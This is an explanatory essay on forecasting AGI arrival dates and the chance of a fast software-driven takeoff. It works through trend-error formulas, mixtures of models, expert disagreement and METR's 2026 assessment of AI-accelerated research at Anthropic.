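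Davidson admits that his arguments for the first-year chance are all fairly weak. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of his method, calls the method useless on the grounds that AI research had no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson answers this kind of complaint by saying that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a reasonable curve. That seems right, but it means the forecaster's judgment determines the curve, and the formula mostly keeps that judgment consistent over time.

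A more serious limitation today is that, by design, the method leaves out what AI can do. With *N* at 300 and 70 years of failure, the formula now gives a probability of 10/379, or less than 3%, for the ten years to the end of 2036. It would give the same figure if no AI in 2026 could write a sentence. Base rates are still a useful reminder that ambitious projects often take several decades, but a forecaster with better evidence should not give them much weight for the next few years.

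### A trend and its likely error

A forecaster who extends a trend should also say how far off the forecast might be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for this error and tests it on the costs of many technologies.

They used logarithms, so that a fall from $10 to $5 counts the same as a fall from $1 to 50 cents. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks last. After a bad year, the cost continues from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old line. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The variance of the forecast's error is

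*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

The first part comes from *τ* future shocks, each with variance *K*², which together contribute *τK*². The second part comes from not knowing the drift exactly. An estimate of the drift from *m* noisy changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and because the same error repeats every year, it contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

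The second part is larger when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back. With five years of data and a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 10 + 20, so two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the true rate of progress. With twenty years of data, it equals 10 + 5, and that share falls to one-third.

For example, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a drift of about −0.10 a year, a *K* of 0.15 and 33 years of data. For a forecast of 2030, 17 years ahead, the bracket is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8. Multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.76. The median forecast is that the logarithm of the price falls by 1.7, which gives a price of about $0.15 per watt. The chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 is about 1%, because it would have to be 2.2 standard deviations above the median forecast.

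Farmer and Lafond put that chance at about 5% because they found that the simple formula is too confident. They tested it on past data for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors to Japanese beer, using only six years of costs to forecast later ones. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. After they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. With their correction, the 80% interval for solar panels in 2030 runs from about $0.04 to $0.56.

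The 5% may still be a little optimistic for technology in general, since Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had shown no clear improvement, including nuclear power. They also found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Even so, this method is much better than drawing a line on a chart and guessing the error, because thousands of forecasts support the width of the range.

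### What a single trend leaves out

For AI, the obvious trend to extend is METR's time horizon. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when AI can complete software tasks that take a person about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If today's best models can complete 16-hour tasks, the time horizon has to double about seven times to reach that point.

METR (2026) says its original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but progress seems to have been faster since 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR at first had only six data points supporting a doubling time of three to five months, and its January 2026 update confirmed the acceleration. The forecast date depends heavily on which trend is used.

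| Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 7 | 49 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 70 months | 40 months |

Counting from December 2026, seven doublings end in January 2031 on the slower trend and in April 2029 on the faster one.

The random-walk formula can easily miss this difference. Suppose the forecaster fits the slower trend to six years of data and thinks yearly progress varies around it by only half a doubling. After 28 months, the formula gives a median of four doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The chance of seven doublings by then is about 0.04%, although on the faster trend it would be about 50%.

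The yearly shock of half a doubling is probably too small. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more, and extending their relationship to AI gives yearly shocks of about 1.3 doublings. The chance of seven doublings in 28 months is then roughly one in ten. This forecast is more sensible, but it applies their relationship to a technology that improves faster than any in their data.

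It is also unclear which years to use. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, longer histories gave better forecasts because most rates of improvement were fairly stable. This favors the seven-month trend. But in 2024 AI companies changed how they train models, and if that caused the acceleration, data from earlier years may be of little use for predicting future progress.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, describes a forecast that tried to allow for both and soon looked too low. The older trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. The forecast was higher, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Ten more months of growth from there would give about 32 hours on the seven-month trend and 68 on the four-month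 trend, and the second figure is well above the forecast's 80th percentile.

The starting point is uncertain too. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated the same model's horizon at about 38 hours on a different benchmark, with a 95% interval from 22 to 62. Horizons on that benchmark doubled every 4.8 months, so the gap between 12 and 38 hours represents about eight months of progress. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the forecaster's starting figure is near the limit of what METR can measure reliably.

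A trend can also end. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but a curve that later levels off looks almost exponential in its early part. Small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, uses a large share of companies' computing budgets. But progress could speed up further if AI does more of the research.

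The forecaster's largest assumption is which time horizon counts as AGI. In an interview summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that nobody knows the answer, even if the trend continues perfectly. METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers a computer can score. A person's job usually involves colleagues, unclear aims and knowledge picked up over years. AI might complete year-long software tasks and still be unable to run a company, and forecasters could not learn this in advance from any amount of data on software tasks.

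### Mixing models instead of choosing one

A forecaster who is unsure which model is right should give each one a probability and combine their predictions. Doing so can move the late end of the forecast by decades.

Suppose AGI needs one missing idea, and the forecaster doesn't know whether researchers are close to finding it. The hazard rate, the chance of finding it in a given year if nobody has found it before, is either 2% or 20%, and the forecaster considers these equally likely. Using the average hazard rate, 11%, for every year gives the wrong probability of finding the idea over any period longer than a year.

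| Years | No arrival if the hazard is 2% | No arrival if it is 20% | Mixture of the two | Single hazard of 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 90% | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 13 | 77% | 5% | 41% | 22% |
| 30 | 55% | 0.1% | 27% | 3% |

The chance that AGI has not arrived after 13 years is 77% (0.98¹³) with the low hazard and 5% (0.8¹³) with the high one. The average is 41%, almost twice the 22% from a single hazard of 11%. If researchers are far from the idea, AGI will probably still be missing after 13 years, no matter how quickly they would have found it had they been close. The 90th percentile of the mixture is about 80 years away, compared with 20 years for the single hazard.

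Uncertainty about the process therefore makes late dates more likely than a single process with the same average hazard would. But it can also make a forecast earlier. Someone who had been sure of the 2% hazard, and then accepted that 20% was equally plausible, would move a lot of probability to the next few years.

The weights should also change as time passes. Five years without AGI are much more likely under the low hazard (90%) than under the high one (33%). If AGI hasn't arrived after five years, the weight on the low hazard therefore rises from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.33), or 73%. The chance of arrival in the following year falls from 11% to about 7%, although neither hazard has changed.

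Laplace's rule does the same with many possible yearly chances of success at once. It starts by treating every chance between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and each year without success shifts weight toward the lower ones.

A forecaster can use the same method to combine the trends with the possibility that they measure the wrong thing. In the next table, which uses invented inputs, the first two rows assume that AGI arrives after seven more doublings of the time horizon, with some allowance for error. The third assumes that AGI needs a further idea, which arrives with a hazard of 3% a year.

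| Chance of AGI by the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| A missing idea | 11% | 24% | 44% | 64% |
| Mixture with weights of 30%, 30% and 40% | 47% | 68% | 78% | 86% |
| Mixture with weights of 15%, 15% and 70% | 29% | 46% | 61% | 75% |

The first mixture has its median in 2031, but its 90th percentile is after 2070. The second has its median around the start of 2038. Even a much better estimate of the doubling time would hardly change the late part of either distribution, which depends almost entirely on the weight given to the missing-idea scenario and the hazard rate for finding that idea.

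Adding more models helps only if they can be wrong for different reasons. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts that extended the fall in cost over time, which it calls Moore's law. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. A mixture of five benchmark trends would probably have the same problem, because slower growth in computing power would affect them all. A forecaster who treated them as five independent sources would get a range that was much too narrow.

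Nobody has a reliable way to choose the weights. For solar panels, forecasters could check which model had worked best in the past, but AGI hasn't happened, so there is no track record to check. It seems best to try several sets of weights and report how much the date changes, as in the last two rows of the table.

### Experts who disagree

Other people's forecasts are another source of evidence. Ord argues in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among experts should lead people to have broad distributions. In early 2025, Dario Amodei thought that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both know the subject well, so someone who gives a narrow range around either date has to assume that many equally informed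 people are wrong. But in disagreements between equals, the other side is right about half the time.

Ord adds that individual experts, including those famous for predicting early dates, already have broad distributions. The table compares his distribution with Kokotajlo's as of early 2026.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress |
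| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to some time after 2050 | 3 to 100 years away |

The medians are eight years apart, but the ranges overlap for most of their length. Ord thinks his milestone will probably take more than a decade, but he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so he still wants governments to prepare for it soon. The ranges for superintelligence are even wider. A commenter on the Forethought essay notes that Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2195.

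A forecaster should combine experts' forecasts by mixing their distributions, as with models, instead of averaging their dates. If one expert is confident of 2029 and another of 2047, the average is 2038, a year that neither considers likely. Ord thinks mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra is a reasonable approach.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, and mixing forecasts of different events would artificially widen the range. In his essay, Ord gives three examples of transformative AI: AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. A commenter on Forethought's essay objects that these could happen years apart and need three separate distributions. Ord accepts that they could happen at different times, but says he knows of no precise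 definition that would serve his purpose, which is to estimate how long people have to prepare. That is a fair reason to care about a vague milestone, but it is still better to forecast the three events separately so that readers can see how much of the range comes from the vagueness.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. This supports Ord, because it suggests that the evidence leaves room for many dates.

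His argument is weaker if some experts are much better than others at this kind of forecast, but so far nobody can identify them. Experts can also be wrong together. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Agreement among AI experts would therefore be a poor reason to choose a very narrow range, especially if they talk to each other and read the same benchmark results.

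One commenter on Forethought's essay thinks the disagreement shouldn't change a forecast much. This commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five, and says that giving weight to other people's views makes the distribution a bit wider and the median a bit later, but also raises the chance of a very early date. Someone who has studied the arguments closely can reasonably rely on them more than on a survey of opinion, but it is hard to tell whether one's own arguments are the good ones.

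A bigger worry is that a broad distribution can hide a refusal to weigh new evidence. Someone who gives some probability to every date from next year to the next century will be surprised by almost nothing that happens in a single year. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how quickly opinions changed as signs of faster progress accumulated. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools". Ord's median was 2038 in his essay and was still 2038 when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2026.

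His median could stay the same even if he took the evidence into account. In the first mixture above, suppose new benchmark results are three times as likely on the four-month trend as on the seven-month trend, and twice as likely if AGI needs a missing idea as on the seven-month trend. The weights on the two trends change from 30% each to 45% and 15%, but the weight on a missing idea stays at 40%. The forecast for 2030 rises from 47% to about 53%, and the late part of the distribution hardly changes. Ord's main doubts are of this kind. He thinks recent AI has improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten.

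However, someone can always propose another layer. In July, Ord said that AI had not shown it could choose interesting mathematical questions or invent new branches of mathematics, which he considers more impressive than proving a difficult theorem. In September, Quanta Magazine reported a Navier-Stokes proof by OpenAI's AI, and in November Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Ord's doubts were about other abilities, so these proofs are weaker evidence for him than for someone who had doubted that AI could solve famous problems. But if AI invents a new branch of mathematics, or learns to run a café at a profit without first failing at thousands of them, he should put much less weight on the possibility that an idea is missing. A forecaster with similar doubts could write down now how far each of these two achievements would move the median.

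## Estimating the chance of a fast takeoff

A forecaster with a distribution for the date of AGI must still estimate how quickly AI would improve around that date and afterward. Most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then makes further improvements faster. Software here means training methods, training data and the programs that run a model, but not chips. A company can change its software in days, while a chip factory takes years to build, so the loop could run very quickly if it runs at all.

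### Help against difficulty

Two effects compete in the loop. Better AI does more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. A simple equation combines the two:

dA/dt = A^(1 + *d*)

*A* is AI's level of ability, starting at 1, and *d* is the balance between the extra help and the extra difficulty. If *d* is 0, the two cancel out and ability grows exponentially. If *d* is positive, the help outweighs the difficulty and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *d* is negative, each doubling takes longer. The solution is *A* = (1 − *dt*)^(−1/*d*), or *e*^*t* when *d* is 0.

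| Time | *d* = −0.2 | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

One unit of time is the time ability would take to grow 2.7-fold at its starting pace. After one unit, someone with noisy measurements could hardly tell the columns apart, but after four units the largest number is about 165 times the smallest.

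When *d* is 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the previous one. The first takes about 0.65 units, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to five units, which is why ability becomes infinite at that point. No real technology can do this, because experiments take time, chips can do only so many calculations a second, and there must be some limit to how efficient a program can get. The equation omits these limits, so it must become inaccurate before five units, and it doesn't show how far AI would get by then.

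The more practical problem is that *d* is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose doubling the amount of AI labor multiplies the pace of research by 2^*p*, and each doubling of ability makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^*b*. Then *d* is *p* − *b*. If *p* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and progress accelerates. But if each estimate could be off by 20%, *d* could be anything from −0.12 to 0.32. After four units of time, ability is about 26 at the low end of that range and already infinite at the high end.

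An error of 20% would be excellent in this field. A forecaster's probability of acceleration is the probability they assign to *d* > 0. When their best estimate of *d* is close to 0, a small correction to *p* or *b* can substantially change that probability.

Researchers usually report the ratio *r* = *p*/*b* instead of the difference, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. They estimate *r* by comparing how fast research effort and software efficiency have grown. If software efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of total research, *r* is 1.2. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates such returns for several kinds of software, including computer chess, but notes that frequent measurements of software progress are rare. Research effort is also hard to measure, because AI companies use ideas published by people who aren't on their payrolls.

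### Davidson's estimates

In 2023 Tom Davidson gave probabilities for how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff shorter than | Main estimate | Counting tasks in AI research only | Main definition, if AGI needs much less computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
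| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower when measured only by tasks in AI research. Davidson expected AI to automate that research before the rest of the economy, so the measured period starts earlier. The last column assumes that training AGI takes 100,000 times less computing power than his median estimate. He warned at the time that the probabilities were still changing and were not robust. They are now mainly of historical interest because he also thought AGI was unlikely by 2030 and has since been surprised by how much AI speeds up research.

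*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, starts later, when AI has fully automated AI research. It assumes that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labor increases 900-fold. It also assumes that the number of chips stays the same and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The results depend mainly on three inputs.

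| Input | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers, and simple economic models |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past research effort and software efficiency, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | A million to ten quadrillion times | Comparison with how efficiently people learn, and a lot of guesswork |

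The simulation assumes that room for improvement is limited, so progress doesn't continue to infinity. With each doubling, *r* falls a little, and it reaches zero at the limit, where progress stops. Nobody knows where the limit is, and the paper calls this a massive remaining uncertainty.

The simulation draws values from these ranges many times. In about 60% of runs, more than three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace happens within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years' worth does. The same amounts of progress happen within four months in about 40% and 10% of runs.

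These results depend heavily on the initial speed-up, as a short calculation shows. The paper assumes that software has caused half of recent AI progress, so without more chips, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. If software kept its initial speed-up for a full year, that speed-up would have to be at least six-fold to give three years of AI progress and at least 20-fold to give ten. The chances of drawing values that high from the paper's range are about 60% and 17%, almost the same as the results of the full simulation. The feedback loop seems to speed up some runs and slow down others by amounts that roughly cancel out.

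So a forecaster who wants to know whether three years of progress will happen in one should care at least as much about the initial speed-up as about *r*. Unfortunately, much of the evidence for it comes from asking people to imagine it. Five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be with 900 times as much research labor, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their totals were, on average, almost three times as high as their overall estimates.

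### Do experiments limit the loop?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power. Whether a software feedback loop can keep accelerating depends heavily on how well researchers can replace extra experiments with extra thinking, for example by choosing better experiments or running them on smaller models.

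Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labor can replace chips in research. If the elasticity is 1 or more, adding labor can increase research effort without limit, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. The table shows total research effort if AI multiplies labor while chips stay the same, and the two start out equally important.

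| Labor multiplied by | No ceiling (elasticity 1) | Ceiling of 16 (elasticity 0.8) | Ceiling of 2 (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 11 | 2.0 |

If there is a ceiling on what extra AI labor can add, the loop eventually fades, because more labor adds almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find. But with a ceiling of 16, research could still become several times faster before that happens. At ten times the labor, a ceiling of 16 looks much like no ceiling, so a company that has only recently started to speed up can't learn much about which it faces.

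*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its two statistical models gave contradictory results. In the baseline, labor could easily replace computing power. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, the two were complements, so adding labor alone would soon stop speeding up research. The second result makes sense if researchers have to test ideas on AI models close to the largest ones, because each test then needs more computing power every year. The baseline is more realistic if small tests are enough. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to settle which is right.

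Other evidence suggests that chips matter less. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If another tenfold cut had the same effect, 100 times as many researchers sharing the same chips would each work at 36% of the normal pace, and together they would do 36 times as much. This estimate ignores duplicated work and relies on the researchers' guesses about a situation far from their experience.

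Ramez Naam, a technology writer and one of the skeptics, estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. One of his arguments in September was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Evidence from inside Anthropic has since weakened that argument, but his main estimate could still be right, because a company can double its pace without a self-sustaining loop.

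In a July note from METR (2026), two researchers who cowrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list other things that could stop an acceleration, including a shortage of data and AI that is good at improving algorithms but not at the rest of the research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain part of the self-improvement loop is how better AI affects the pace of algorithmic progress.

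### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. For just over eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

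METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
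|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may adapt its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first is more worrying for a forecaster, because part of the doubling would then be measurement error. The index also becomes less able to measure progress as models approach perfect scores on its benchmarks.

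Outsiders cannot easily check the doubling by testing public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at those models could see steady progress except for one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos. Adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that public models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure.

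METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the acceleration other than AI. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

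Anthropic's figures are consistent with a large role for AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" is Anthropic's own category, and a model could lead a lot of work that contributes little. METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

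Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

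Readers can at least see how METR estimated the doubling and how much other methods change it, but for the 80% they mostly have to trust METR's judgment. METR's staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's role, and Mowshowitz notes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. But the 80% is still a guess, so a forecaster should also try 50%.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

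The assessment is mainly evidence against the view that chips impose a very low ceiling on the pace of research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress could hardly have doubled if extra research labor were nearly useless without faster growth in computing power. He still finds it plausible that chips will limit research to several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only on larger models, so small experiments would never find them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

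### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by some factor, called the labor uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an uplift of 4 as the point at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having its technical employees get four hours of work done in every hour. That work includes meetings, reading and thinking, as well as writing code.

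In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that the uplift at Anthropic may be around 10. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. If total progress doubles to four units and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Algorithmic progress is therefore three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds of progress to begin with, the answer is 2.5. Cotra uses 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
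2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and the company gets no extra computing power for experiments, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. To go three times as fast, the company needs nine times as much labor. A range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Since the number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate, AI has to supply more and more labor just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift may have reached about 10.

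The logic is sound, and its most useful lesson is that labor uplift should be much larger than the speed-up in overall progress. But squaring a number magnifies any error in it. The next table repeats the first two steps with different inputs, assuming that algorithms caused half of earlier progress. The weight of labor is its importance relative to experiments, so at 50% the two are equally important.

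| Overall speed-up due to AI | Weight of labor | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 50% | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.7 | 70% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 | 30% | 2.4 | 18 |
| 1.3 | 50% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 5 | 25 |

An overall speed-up of 1.3 is the low end of METR's range, and roughly what the 1.4 figure for all developers becomes if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. So METR's numbers are consistent with a labor uplift from about 3 to 25, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra also says an uplift substantially above or below 10 is plausible.

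Someone who thinks the supply of chips for experiments seriously limits research should infer a larger labor uplift from the same speed-up, because the extra labor must have produced it despite that limit. With a ceiling of 16 on research effort, a speed-up of 2.4 in algorithms requires an uplift of 7.4 instead of 5.8. With a ceiling of 2, that speed-up would have been impossible. This reasoning assumes that Anthropic did not also greatly increase its computing power for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether it did.

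Cotra points out that the estimate of 10 is close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic's employees report informally. This is weaker support than it looks, because a gain in speed can overstate the gain in value, and people can misjudge their own speed. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because they used it for work they would not otherwise have bothered to do. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but people may be no better at judging how much AI helps them.

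According to the Redwood Research article from April, Anthropic's labor uplift was very unlikely to have reached even 4 by then. If both that assessment and Cotra's estimate are right, the uplift more than doubled in about half a year.

Even a tenfold uplift could raise the pace of AI progress once without making it keep accelerating. Progress will keep accelerating by itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research labor to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Cotra warns that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

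Davidson's article about the METR report divides this question into three links. Better AI provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress on benchmarks produced such a large increase in labor. He has raised his estimates of the other two only slightly. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration still have to explain it. Either research effort produced more progress than expected, or something else, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also grew much faster. Davidson now considers an accelerating loop more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way."

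### Turning the inputs into a probability

The methods for estimating a date also work here, with one addition. The forecaster has to find out which guesses the answer depends on.

1. Define a fast takeoff in numbers, such as three years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace within one year of AI fully automating AI research.
2. Choose a distribution for each input. At a minimum these are the initial speed-up, *r*, the room for improvement and the degree to which labor can replace computing power.
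3. Have a computer draw a value for each input, simulate what follows, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Record the share of runs in which progress accelerates after automation and the share that meet the definition of a fast takeoff. These are different events. A run with an initial speed-up of 10 can meet the definition even if progress then slows down.
5. Shift each distribution that comes mainly from guesswork, run the simulation again, and report how much the answer changes.

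The last step matters most. The next table starts with the ranges from the 2025 Forethought paper, then halves or doubles every value in them. The second and third rows use the simplifying assumption that software keeps its initial speed-up for a year.

| Outcome | Input changed | All values halved | Original range | All values doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates after automation | *r* | 27% | 58% | 90% |
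| At least three years of progress in one | Initial speed-up | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| At least ten years of progress in one | Initial speed-up | 0% | 17% | 42% |

Nobody can currently show that these inputs are accurate to within a factor of two, so a forecaster who reports only "58%" is hiding most of the uncertainty. Reporting "between 27% and 90%, depending on the returns to research" is much more accurate.

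The inputs should not vary independently. If computing power for experiments matters a lot, the initial speed-up will be small and *r* will be low. A simulation that draws the initial speed-up and *r* separately will produce too many mixed cases and too few in which all the inputs favor a fast takeoff or all prevent one. One solution is to draw the importance of computing power first and calculate the other two inputs from it.

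New evidence can then rule out some of the runs. A forecaster could keep only those in which AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.3 to 3 by late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did something similar with the AI Futures Project's model and moved their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. But even the most aggressive version of their earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up of 1.7 they inferred from METR's report. The remaining runs were therefore ones they had considered very unlikely, and the model itself may be wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast became slower.

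Finally, all these probabilities assume that AI fully automates AI research and that nobody stops it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that automation happens by the end of 2030, and an 80% chance that, if it does, no government or company pauses the work. With a 60% chance of three years of progress in the following year, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%. Using the range of 35% to 85% from the table instead, it is anywhere from 14% to 34%. The forecaster could report this as follows:

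I put the chance of a fast takeoff that starts by the end of 2030 at about 24%. I call a takeoff fast if at least three years of progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2024, happens within a year. The chance could reasonably be as low as 14% or as high as 34%, because I am guessing how much faster software would improve once AI does all the research.

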